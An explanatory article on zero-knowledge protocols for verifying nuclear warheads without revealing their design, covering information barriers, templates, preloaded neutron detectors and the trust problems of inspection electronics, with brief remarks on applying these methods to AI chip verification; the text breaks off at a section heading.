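# Zero-knowledge inspection of nuclear warheads and its lessons for AI verification

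## The problem of proving a warhead genuine without revealing its design

Zero-knowledge inspection confirms that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead without revealing anything about its design to the inspecting country. Physicists and cryptographers have worked on methods for doing this since 2012, for use in treaties that would limit or dismantle individual warheads, though no such treaty exists yet. The methods combine radiation measurements with a branch of cryptography in which one party convinces another that a claim is true without disclosing anything else. Since 2023, some researchers have looked to the same methods for agreements on artificial intelligence, under which the owner of a data centre might have to show what its chips are doing without exposing its models.

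### Why treaties counted missiles and bombers

Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors checked them by counting the vehicles that carry them. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, July 2012) explains that this was practical because each deployed weapon belongs to a missile silo, a submarine or a bomber, which are distinctive and easy to count. Under the START I treaty of 1991, each missile or bomber was assigned a certain number of warheads, so a count of launchers gave an upper limit on deployed warheads, though not necessarily the actual number.

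New START, which the two countries signed in 2010 and which expired in February 2026, came closer to the weapons themselves. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how it worked. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and told the other how many were on each missile. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, pick one missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each protect one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as inspectors could still count them. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have had none to count.

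So the inspectors counted covered shapes and assumed that each one held a warhead. That was reasonable under a cap on deployed weapons, because a dummy on a missile counts against the host's limit and the host gains little by using one.

New START did not track or limit warheads once they had left their launchers, and the Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that the treaty did not require the destruction of any warheads. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, told Taranto (2016), in *Nuclear Science*, that negotiators had not yet taken up warhead verification partly because it might expose classified information.

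A later treaty might cover every warhead a country owns, including short-range weapons, weapons in storage and weapons waiting for dismantlement. In storage, inspectors would not have a silo or submarine as evidence of what is in the container. The incentive to cheat would also reverse, because a country that earns credit for each warhead it dismantles could hand over a convincing dummy, collect the credit and keep the real weapon. An inspector would need to tell the two apart.

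### Host and inspector

The country that owns the warhead is the host, and the party that checks the host's claim that it is genuine is the inspector. Cryptographers call them the prover and the verifier. The host fears that a measurement good enough to identify a warhead will also reveal how to build one or where it is vulnerable. The inspector fears a hoax, an object that the host falsely presents as a genuine warhead.

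*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of hoax. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but the wrong material. For example, the host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium, which has a less useful mixture of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons). A geometric hoax has the right isotopes in the right amounts, but in a form that would not work as a weapon, such as rough slabs of plutonium instead of precisely engineered spherical shells. To catch both, an inspection has to measure the object's shape as well as the mass and isotopic makeup of its plutonium, all of which the host wants to keep secret.

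### Attributes and templates

Weapons laboratories have tried two ways of deciding whether an object is a warhead. In the attribute method, host and inspector agree beforehand on properties that a warhead should have, and an instrument shows whether the object has them. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* gives "more than 2 kg of plutonium" as an example. The method needs no secret reference data, and the inspector can test the instrument on unclassified material.

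The weakness of checking a warhead against a list of attributes is that the host knows the thresholds. The United States has declassified the statement that, hypothetically, 4 kg of plutonium is enough for one nuclear explosive. If the threshold were 2 kg, a host could split slightly more than 4 kg between two containers and present them as two warheads. Tighter thresholds and longer lists would make this harder, but the more closely a list describes a real warhead, the more it reveals of the design the host wants to protect.

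The template method replaces the list with a comparison. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) describes the steps: measure the radiation signature of an item known to be a nuclear weapon or weapon component, store that signature securely, and later compare other items with it, within a carefully chosen tolerance. The method only has to show that one object matches another, so no one has to say what a warhead consists of. For that reason, specialists generally consider it harder to cheat. It can distinguish one warhead type from another and show that nobody has removed fissile material from an item on its way to dismantlement.

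A match shows that a warhead is genuine only if the reference item, the object that both sides accept as genuine, really is. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, that all the items a host declares could be identical to one another and equivalent to an empty container. The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a launch site, choose a missile on active duty and take one of its warheads as the reference. The argument is that a country is unlikely to keep dummies on the missiles it relies on for deterrence. That seems right for most of an arsenal, but it is a judgement about the host's behaviour that no radiation detector can confirm. Somebody must then keep watch over the chosen warhead, sometimes called the "golden warhead", for as long as it serves as the reference.

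In their traditional form, both methods also need an information barrier, which is equipment that measures the secret data but displays only pass or fail. Both sides must trust this equipment.

### Completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge

An inspection must satisfy three requirements whose names come from cryptography. Completeness means that genuine items pass. Soundness means that false items fail with high probability, even when the host does its best to deceive. Zero-knowledge means that an honest host's proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

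Completeness, soundness and secrecy are each easy to achieve alone. A box that always shows a green light is complete, because it accepts every genuine warhead, and it reveals nothing about the design, but it also accepts every hoax. If the light were always red, the test would be sound, because it would reject every hoax, but it would reject genuine warheads too. Giving the inspector a full set of X-rays and a sample of the plutonium would make the inspection complete and sound but reveal the design.

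Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs for mathematical statements in the 1980s. Ordinary proofs reveal more than they need to. For example, Glaser and colleagues explain that the natural way to prove that a large number is not prime is to write down its factors, which also tells the other party what the factors are. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the statement is true. It replaces the written proof with an exchange in which the doubting party asks unpredictable questions and becomes more confident with each correct answer. In a warhead inspection, the standard would be that the inspector's beliefs about the design are the same after the inspection as before.

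The protocol guarantees secrecy only to honest hosts. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) states that a host who departs from the protocol or tries to prove something false loses the guarantee of secrecy, while an inspector who departs from it loses the guarantee of soundness. A host who presents a fake warhead therefore risks revealing secrets as well as being caught.

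### Commitment, then a random challenge

Most of these exchanges have the same two steps. The host first makes a commitment, a record that fixes its data without revealing it, so that the inspector can check the data later. The inspector then issues a randomly chosen challenge. A host that knew the challenge in advance, or could change its data after hearing it, could prepare an answer to suit. Once it has committed, a cheating host can pass only if the challenge happens to be one it can answer.

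A commitment can be a physical object, such as film in a sealed envelope. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests photographing the detectors after a measurement and leaving the film undeveloped. The host can then check the detectors in private for secrets exposed by accident, and the inspector can later develop the film to confirm that the host has not altered the detectors.

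The usual tool for digital data is a hash, a short fingerprint that is calculated from a file by a standard method and changes if the file does. The host publishes the hash first and the file, or part of it, later. The inspector then repeats the calculation and checks whether the hashes match. If the file is short enough to guess, the host adds a long random number to it before hashing it. Otherwise, the inspector could hash every plausible file until one matched.

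### The marble example

Glaser and his co-authors explain their protocol with marbles, and Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* gives a version with numbers. The host has two cups and claims they hold the same number of marbles, N. The inspector must confirm this without learning N. The two agree on a total of 100. The host privately puts 100 − N marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector then chooses which cup goes into which bucket, the host pours, and the inspector counts the marbles in each bucket.

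Suppose N is 37. Each bucket starts with 63 marbles, and both end with 100 whichever way the inspector pairs them. The inspector knew before the count that an honest host would produce 100 in each bucket whatever N was, so the count doesn't reveal N.

Now suppose that the host is cheating. The reference cup holds 37 marbles and the other cup, the hoax, holds 20. If the host puts 63 marbles in each bucket, the bucket that receives the hoax will total 83, and the inspector will always catch the cheat. The host's best plan is to fit each bucket to its own cup, with 63 marbles in one and 80 in the other. The inspector then tosses a coin to decide which cup goes into which bucket. If the pairing matches the host's plan, both buckets total 100 and the hoax passes. If not, they total 117 and 83, and the inspector learns that the cups differ and, if the buckets were fitted to the cups, that they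 differ by 17 marbles. The cheat therefore survives with probability 1/2.

In the original 2012 version, by Glaser and colleagues, the inspector checked the buckets directly. The host prepared ten pairs of buckets and put the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair. The inspector chose nine pairs to open, and the host used the tenth for the cups. A host who had doctored one pair would escape detection only if the inspector left that pair unopened, a one-in-ten chance. The later version needs fewer buckets. It also has a fixed total, which makes it suitable for a radiation detector, because the host can expose the detector beforehand so that a genuine item brings the count to an agreed value.

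Digital proofs can give the same even odds of catching a cheater. Marleau and colleagues describe a host who wants to prove that it knows the factors of a large public number M. Finding square roots modulo M (in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by M) is easy for anyone who knows the factors and very hard for anyone else. The inspector sends a number S that has a square root. The host picks a secret random number r and sends back two values, r² and S × r². The inspector may ask for the square root of either one, but not both. An honest host answers with r or with r times the root of S, and the inspector learns nothing about the root of S from either answer alone. An impostor can rig the two values so that it can answer one of the questions, but not both, so each challenge exposes it half the time.

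### Repetition and sampling

A one-in-two chance of catching a cheat would not satisfy a treaty partner, so the inspector repeats the test. The host refills the buckets and the inspector tosses the coin again. Because the tosses are independent, a cheating host goes undetected through k rounds with probability (1/2)^k. That is about 3% after five rounds, 0.1% after ten, and roughly one in a million after twenty.

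Each round of warhead measurements takes time on a neutron source, and Philippe and colleagues concede in their 2015 paper that many repetitions may be impractical, but they point out that a large group of warheads makes most of them unnecessary. Suppose the host presents one reference item and 25 others that it says are identical. The host prepares 26 photographic negatives, one for each item, and the inspector assigns them to the items at random. If one of the 25 is a hoax with a negative made to match, the host escapes detection only if that negative is assigned to that item. The chance of this is 1 in 26, so the inspector detects the fraud with 96% probability in a single round. More hoaxes generally lower the host's chance of success, because every negative made for a hoax must be assigned to a hoax. But if all 25 are identical hoaxes, the chance is again 1 in 26, because only the reference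 item differs and the host needs only its negative to be assigned correctly.

A different calculation applies when the inspector cannot test everything and picks items at random from a large stock. If a share p of the items is faulty, one random check misses the faults with probability 1 − p, and n checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

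1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the items are faulty and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of missing every fault is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector finds at least one about 95% of the time. The size of the stock makes little difference. Three hundred checks work almost as well for a million items as for ten thousand, and slightly better for a small stock, because the inspector does not test the same item twice. The share of faulty items matters much more. If only one item in a thousand is faulty, the same 300 checks find a fault about 26% of the time.

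The formula also assumes that a check always detects a faulty item. If a check detects one only half the time, as a single round of marbles does, the effective share of faults is p/2, and the 95% falls to about 78%. The inspector can make up for this by doing about twice as many checks.

### Counting radiation

Unlike the number of marbles in a bucket, a radiation detector's count varies from one run to the next, which matters for secrecy. When particles arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the count follows the Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore the square root of the mean, so a detector that records 10,000 particles on average will typically come within about 100 of that number.

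Host and inspector can therefore agree only on an average total, and the spread around it must reveal as little as the total does. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, use the fact that the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, whose mean is the sum of the two means. If the agreed average is 10,000 and a genuine warhead lets through 3,000 particles on average, the host first exposes the detector to a dose that averages 7,000. The final count then follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10,000, just as it would if the warhead let through an average of 5,000 and the host supplied the other 5,000. The inspector could have produced such a count with a random-number generator, without measuring the warhead.

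This works only if the host's contribution is random too. If the host could put exactly 7,000 counts into the detector every time, all the variation would come from the warhead, and the total would typically differ from 10,000 by about 55, the square root of 3,000. An inspector with enough of these totals could square the spread and recover the 3,000.

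## Electronic information barriers and the trust problem

Before anyone proposed zero-knowledge inspection, weapons laboratories tried to protect warhead secrets with information barriers, in which a sealed computer analyses the detector's readings and the inspector sees only a green or red light. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began work on one of the first barriers in the late 1980s, and researchers in Russia, Britain, Norway and China later built others. Several worked well as instruments, but it was much harder to get two countries that distrust each other to trust the same device.

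### An attribute system: the Trilateral Initiative's AVNG

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways for the agency to check plutonium from weapons without learning its secret form. According to Smith's *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography from Los Alamos National Laboratory, all three helped develop the project's instrument, the AVNG. Scientists at VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, built the device with support from two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore.

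The AVNG checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. This ratio is low in weapons-grade plutonium and usually higher in plutonium from power reactors.

A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming out of a sealed canister. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the relative intensities at those energies give the isotopic ratio. A neutron multiplicity counter detects neutrons that arrive in bursts. Plutonium-240 nuclei often split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the rate of bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 the canister holds. The computer then combines the two results.

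Suppose the gamma rays show 1 g of plutonium-240 for every 16 g of plutonium-239, and the neutrons indicate 150 g of plutonium-240. The canister then holds about 2.4 kg of plutonium-239. The ratio is 0.0625 and the total mass is about 2.55 kg, so the object passes all three tests. An object with 4 kg of the same plutonium would produce the same green lights.

Inspectors also needed a way to see that the instrument really measured something. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov and colleagues, 2010) describes a secure mode, which shows only the lights, and an open mode for unclassified material, in which the inspector can see everything the detectors record. The builders demonstrated both modes in Sarov in June 2009 to a joint American and Russian audience, using several multi-kilogram plutonium sources.

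By then the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years. Mayo, Smith and Luke reported in *Progress of the AVNG System* that fabrication was nearly complete in 2005, and the two governments finished the work under a separate agreement on warhead security. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the Initiative still left a useful model agreement that nuclear-armed states and the IAEA could adapt.

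The United States had shown Russian officials its own attribute system at Los Alamos in August 2000. It checked six properties of plutonium. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the visitors chose which sample the operators should measure again, saw the system shut itself down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and then examined the equipment up close. They could see that the system worked on those samples that day, but they could not know what every chip inside it would do in a real inspection.

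### A template system: Sandia's TRIS

Sandia National Laboratories developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. TRIS drew on an earlier system at the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Pantex had used that system since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium warhead cores, called pits, inside their containers.

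TRIS first measures the reference item with a sodium-iodide detector, which blurs gamma-ray energies much more than a germanium detector does. TRIS sorts the gamma rays into a few broad energy ranges, or bins, and stores the count in each bin as the template. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that 16 bins are enough. TRIS measures each candidate warhead in the same way, compares its 16 counts with the template and shows whether they match. Two separate computers share the work inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

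A comparison of this kind takes a few minutes, whereas an attribute measurement can take several hours. Yan and Glaser report that TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components, including pits, in tests at Pantex, which was good evidence that the physics works.

But the template contains secret information, and somebody has to store it between inspections. TRIS also relies on radiation that the object emits by itself. The low-energy gamma rays from uranium-235 are easy to block, so the signal from some uranium weapons may be too weak to make a useful template. Oak Ridge National Laboratory avoided this problem with an instrument that can fire neutrons into the object. In a blind test, the instrument told apart 16 types of weapons and components, but it had no information barrier when Yan and Glaser reviewed it.

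### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007, Britain and Norway started the first joint project between a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to develop an information barrier. The researchers used no real weapons so they could talk freely. They built a mock-up bomb called Odin and used radioactive cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in place of plutonium.

The first prototype confirmed that cobalt-60 was present. The designers intended the second to determine the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. It used an 8-bit microcontroller (a small computer on one chip), and the project published the software and circuit diagrams. In a 2014 paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, Sébastien Philippe and his colleagues at Princeton cited the project as proof that strong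 information barriers are possible. But they doubted that any electronic barrier would convince a truly sceptical host or inspector in a treaty inspection of real warheads.

### Why each side distrusts the box

The inspector worries that a hidden switch could turn the light green for a fake warhead, while the host worries that a hidden channel could leak the measurement, perhaps through a faint radio signal or a memory chip that keeps more than it should. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, call the two demands "seemingly contradictory" because no classified information may get out, yet the inspector must have confidence in a result derived from it.

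It also matters who had the equipment last. If the inspector brings it, the host will want to take it apart before it goes near a warhead, and could alter it in the process. If the host supplies it, the host could have rigged it from the start. Alexander Glaser told Princeton Engineering in *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the site can design the machine to show green whenever the host likes.

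In arms control, certification is the host's check that the equipment is safe near a nuclear weapon and neither stores nor transmits secrets. Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, point out that certification gives the host an excellent opportunity to tamper with the equipment.

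Under New START, inspectors who brought their own neutron detectors had to send them to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly disassemble the detectors during an eight-hour examination, with the inspectors present, and it kept them in its own facility between uses. The inspectors authenticated the detectors mainly by checking that they responded to a calibration source.

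### Custody, random selection and testing

Both sides can ease the problem by designing the equipment together, as the AVNG teams did. Luke's *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* uses that project to examine the pitfalls that arise when a host and an inspector with different requirements share one instrument. A joint design gives the inspector an agreed blueprint but doesn't show that the finished device matches it.

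Joint custody helps with that, because both sides can lock the equipment away under seals meant to reveal tampering by either. A later version of TRIS had a tamper-indicating enclosure with a tag of reflective particles over a weld or joint. The tag gave each box a unique identity and showed whether anyone had opened it. These measures protect against casual tampering, but Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with a nation state's resources could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection.

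Random selection goes further, and works like the ten pairs of buckets in the original marble protocol. The host supplies ten identical copies of a circuit. The inspector chooses one for the measurement and can take the other nine to a laboratory and destroy them to look for alterations. The host can demand the same right to look for leaks. An American attribute system built between 2005 and 2008 used a version of this idea. Its designers bought commercial parts without telling suppliers what they were for, and selected among them at random.

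This works only if the laboratory can find the alteration. Philippe and his co-authors describe a type of hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip, that alters the chemical impurities controlling how the chip's transistors behave. The wiring still looks normal, and at the time they knew of no way to detect such a change. A Trojan might also stay inactive until the conditions of a real inspection trigger it. The inspector would then want to examine the circuit that made the measurement, but the host generally cannot hand it over because the circuit has handled secret data.

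Vavrek and colleagues tried to detect tampering with another method, which they call physical differential fuzz testing. Before giving the equipment to the host, the inspector runs it through a secret sequence of random settings and records the results. After the inspection, the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for differences larger than the random variation in radiation counts.

To test this, the researchers attacked their own sodium-iodide detector. They assumed the host had removed 10% of the weapon's fissile material and knew the inspection would take place between 2 and 3 pm on a particular Friday. Their malicious code made up for the missing radiation by duplicating 10% of the counts, but only during that hour. It left the analysis program untouched, so hashing the program's source code would not have revealed it. But the random settings included the system clock. Of 100 repeated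 measurements, 38 crossed the alarm threshold, compared with none on a clean system. A second attack, which adjusted the counts whenever the total looked wrong, set off the alarm in 70 of 100 measurements, compared with one apparent false alarm on the clean system.

These results are encouraging for a detector whose full output the inspector can read, but they help much less with an information barrier. Vavrek and colleagues note that a barrier typically reduces its measurements to between one and six bits, which leaves little for the inspector to compare. All their tests also used caesium-137, so they would have missed code that activated only when the detector recognised weapons-grade plutonium or uranium.

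### Vintage electronics

If nobody can prove that a complex chip is clean, a simpler chip may be easier to trust. Most designers of information barriers said that they wanted simplicity, but Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that few achieved it. Their comparison of the hardware includes these systems:

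| System | Method | Main processor | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos demonstration, 2000 | Attribute | Intel 386 and 486 | 25–66 MHz |
| Later version of TRIS | Template | AMD 586 and a programmable chip | 133 MHz |
| UK-Norway Initiative | Attribute | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz |
| IBX, 2015 | Template | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz |
| IBX II, 2019 | Template | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz |

The IBX was an earlier device from Glaser's group at Princeton. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) presents it as a cheap platform for comparing approaches, rather than a device for use on real warheads. It had few components, but one was a modern processor with a proprietary design.

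For the IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers and arcade machines. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Hobbyists have photographed its circuits, reconstructed the full diagram and built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a chip has too little computing power to hide much. They also consider it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist.

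They put the processor to work in an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit boards. One supplies high voltage to a standard sodium-iodide detector, and the other converts each pulse from the detector into a number. The computer sorts these numbers into 256 channels and uses a known gamma ray from thorium welding rods, wrapped around the detector, to correct the energy scale. It then merges the channels into 12 broad bins and calculates

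χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the candidate and Tᵢ is the count in the same bin of the template. A small total means that the two match. Random variation alone would give a value of around 11 or 12, and Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100, a figure they call arbitrary and would leave to negotiators.

The reference item in their test was a cobalt-60 source. The false item was the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added further from the detector. They measured each 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. Each measurement collected 262,144 counts, which would take two to three minutes at the rate they expect in a real inspection. In a separate comparison, the old computer's gamma-ray spectrum was practically identical to one from a modern instrument. The program took about 4,000 bytes.

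The test showed that a 1 MHz processor can do the arithmetic, which wasn't obvious beforehand. It is weaker evidence that the device would catch cheating, because cobalt with a little caesium added is much easier to detect than a hoax designed to match all 12 bins. A state could also put a modern circuit in an old package, so inspectors would need to confirm that the chip is really a 6502 from the 1970s. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy, or ways of confirming a component's age, to do this. The digitising board and high-voltage supply need checking too, and the template remains secret, although the researchers were considering storing it on punched cards.

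### What three decades of work produced

A 2026 working draft on verifying AI workloads used this history to argue against building chips that rival states would both have to trust. It claimed that three decades of arms control research had failed to produce mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple custom chips.

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no information barrier had ever satisfied both sides, with the host willing to let it measure classified items and the inspector highly confident in the result. Five years later, after two more international exercises, Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem.

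The exception for very simple chips is less well supported. It implies that both sides trust such chips, but the 6502 device and the UK-Norway barrier were prototypes that their builders tested on harmless sources. The best example of electronics that rivals did accept comes from New START, which allowed inspectors to use neutron detectors with commercial counters that contain microcontroller software. Inspectors used them mainly to confirm that certain objects were *not* nuclear, so a reading revealed very little. This suggests that acceptance depends on how much secret information the equipment handles, as well as on how simple it is.

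"Three decades" also makes the effort sound more sustained than it was. Yan and Glaser note that most work on attribute systems slowed after the late 1990s. One of the main reasons for that work had been a planned store for Russian weapons plutonium at Mayak, but Russia eventually decided to store only unclassified forms of plutonium there, so nobody used the attribute measurements. No treaty has ever required two governments to choose a barrier and use it. The problem therefore remains unsolved, but this record doesn't show that it is insoluble. The technical difficulties are a better reason for pessimism. Some alterations to a chip are invisible, and the inspector cannot examine the device after it has measured a secret. Both difficulties would be worse for a modern processor with billions of transistors.

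The AI draft proposed a design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Glaser, Barak and Goldston had already proposed a more drastic approach for warheads in their 2013 paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. They suggested removing all electronics from the detectors and having the host preload the detectors, so that the detectors would never record the secret on its own.

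## Preloaded detectors and the inspector's random choice, 2012 to 2014

An information barrier measures secret information and then has to hide it from the inspector. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a measurement that revealed no secrets, so that the inspector could see every number the detectors recorded. Alexander Glaser traces the idea to a lunch with David Dobkin, a computer scientist who was then dean of the faculty at Princeton. Glaser said he was interested in verifying warheads without learning anything about them, and Dobkin replied that computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof. Glaser later worked with Boaz Barak, a cryptographer at Microsoft Research, and Robert Goldston, a former director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL). In Microsoft's *Fighting Nuclear Proliferation with Cryptography*, Barak says he helped with the ideas for the protocol and analyzed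 its security mathematically.

The three presented a first version at a conference in July 2012 and a substantially different one in June 2013. Their paper in *Nature* followed in June 2014.

### From random starting numbers to a fixed total

The 2012 paper relied on secret random numbers. Glaser and colleagues imagined a detector that has counted 137,531 neutrons. The last digits of that count are statistical noise, and the first could reveal the design, so their detector would keep only the middle digits. In effect, it would count in steps of 512 and return to zero after every eight steps, so 137,531 would register as 4.

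If the host secretly starts the detector at 5 and the item adds 4, the detector finishes at 1, because the count returns to 0 when it reaches 8. A second detector that also starts at 5 will finish at 1 too if the item in front of it is identical, and the inspector will see that the two readings match. But because the starting number was random, every reading from 0 to 7 was equally likely, so the inspector can't work out from the 1 that the item added 4.

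The return to zero is important for secrecy. Bristol Cryptography Blog (2012) described a version in which the inspector compared ordinary totals, and noted that this would reveal a little about the measurement. For example, if the starting number lies between 0 and 1,000 and the total is 1,030, the item must have contributed at least 30. A wider range of starting numbers makes the leak smaller but does not remove it.

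In computer simulations, the 2012 scheme could distinguish a simplified plutonium pit from one with 800 g of plutonium missing. It could also detect substitutes made of lead, or of plutonium dioxide containing the same mass of plutonium. But the detector was hypothetical. A device that discards digits as it counts would presumably need electronics, which would bring back the problem of trust. The inspector also had to check that both detectors in a pair started at the same number, so the host had to prepare ten pairs and let the inspector open nine.

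By the following spring, the group had replaced the random start with a preload that brings a genuine item's count to a fixed total. With a fixed total, a detector only has to add up neutrons, and some detectors can do that without electronics. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) reported that the inspector would decide on the spot which preloaded detectors to use on which object. At the time, the project had $100,000 from the US State Department and $162,500 from Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons.

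### The protocol step by step

The two sides first select a reference item and the items to compare with it, and seal them all in containers. They then agree on N_max, the total that every detector should show at the end. Glaser and colleagues suggest using the highest count that any detector would record with nothing in the beam. That number depends on the neutron source, the detectors and the exposure time, so agreeing on it reveals nothing about a warhead. It is also convenient because an object in the beam blocks neutrons, so a genuine item should produce a count below N_max, and the host can make up the difference.

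The inspector then announces the directions from which to examine the items and the detector positions to use. A hoax might resemble a warhead from one side only, so letting the inspector choose the directions makes a convincing hoax harder to build. In the 2013 design, the object hangs inside a spherical aluminium container so that the inspector cannot tell which way the object is facing.

The host knows the warhead's design, so it can calculate how many neutrons a genuine item will let through to each detector, and can check this beforehand with simulations or measurements of real warheads. The host then privately exposes each detector to enough neutrons to bring its expected total up to N_max. Detectors that will sit behind thick metal need a large preload, while those just outside the object's outline need almost none. The preloaded array therefore holds a kind of photographic negative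 of the warhead.

The host brings one array for each item. After the host has prepared the arrays, the inspector chooses at random which array goes with which item. A generator then fires 14 MeV (million electronvolt) neutrons through each item at the detectors behind it. Neutrons of this energy penetrate heavy metal well enough to image what is inside, much as X-rays do with a suitcase.

Finally, both sides count what each detector has recorded. If the items match and the host has been honest, every detector shows N_max apart from random variation, and the image is flat. If an item differs, some detectors show too many or too few neutrons.

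### One pixel

Each detector position acts as one pixel of the image. Suppose N_max is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 1,500 counts at one pixel. The host preloads that detector with 3,500 counts, so the total after the exposure is 5,000 on average. Because the count follows a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is the square root of 5,000, or about 71, so a total of 4,930 or 5,080 would not be unusual.

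Now suppose the host presents a hoax containing a lighter metal, which adds 1,800 counts at the same pixel. The total averages 5,300, which is 300 counts, or about 4.2 standard deviations, too high. A genuine item would produce a reading that far from 5,000, in either direction, only about once in 45,000 tries.

An inspector who reads hundreds of detectors has to allow for chance. The 2013 design used 367, and about 17 of them would differ from N_max by more than two standard deviations even if the item were genuine. The inspector therefore needs to judge the readings as a set. One simple test is to average the squared differences from N_max. For a genuine item, this average should be close to N_max, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean.

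With 367 detectors and an N_max of 5,000, the average count for a genuine item would usually fall within about 370 of 5,000. If the hoax added 300 counts at just 20 of the pixels, the average would be about 9,900, so the inspector would not have to rely on any single reading.

This test ignores where each detector was, so Glaser and colleagues point out that the host could shuffle the detectors before the inspector reads them. Two genuine warheads might differ slightly because of manufacturing variations or because one sat a little out of position, and shuffling would stop the inspector from learning where they differ. It would also stop the inspector from seeing whether the suspicious readings cluster together, and such clustering would be good evidence of a real difference.

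### Why a tailored preload fails

A host with a hoax that adds 1,800 counts could preload the detector with 3,200 instead of 3,500, which would bring the total to exactly 5,000. But the host has to prepare two arrays without knowing which one the inspector will use for the hoax and which for the reference item.

If it tailors both arrays to the hoax, the hoax passes, but the reference item totals only 4,700, which reveals the cheating. If it tailors one array to each item, the coin toss determines whether the cheating is detected, as in the marble game. The wrong assignment produces totals of 4,700 behind the reference item and 5,300 behind the hoax.

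The host might also preload both detectors with a compromise value of 3,350. The reference item then totals 4,850 and the hoax 5,150, whichever way the inspector assigns the arrays. Each total is only about 2.1 standard deviations from 5,000, and a genuine item would differ by that much about one time in 30, so this could work at a single pixel. It would be much less likely to work over a whole image, because if every pixel were wrong by that amount, the average squared difference would be about five and a half times what it should be. Philippe and colleagues note that even when the errors are smaller, repeated tests would expose preloads set between the two values.

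In the 2013 paper, the inspector made more choices than in later versions. The host offered detectors in pairs, and the inspector decided separately for each pair which detector to use on the test item and which on the reference item. A hoax that differed noticeably at 20 positions would pass only if all 20 choices happened to favor the host, a chance of about one in a million. In slides from 2015, Glaser and Goldston have the inspector assign whole arrays, which are easier to handle but give a tailored hoax an even chance of passing each round.

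The inspector may not need to measure the reference item every time. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the possibility of a measurement may be enough to deter a host from tailoring the preloads. This seems reasonable as long as the inspector sometimes does measure the item, because the host has to finish its preparations before it knows whether the inspector will.

In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) considered this late choice one of the most important parts of the proposal. In most earlier schemes, the host controlled the measurement to protect its secrets, which left the inspector with little reason to believe the result. The choice gives the inspector an active part without access to the secret data. The panel also saw that the choice does not depend on neutrons or preloads, and that inspectors could use it with any measurement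 sensitive enough to detect the relevant differences.

### Why a flat, noisy image reveals nothing

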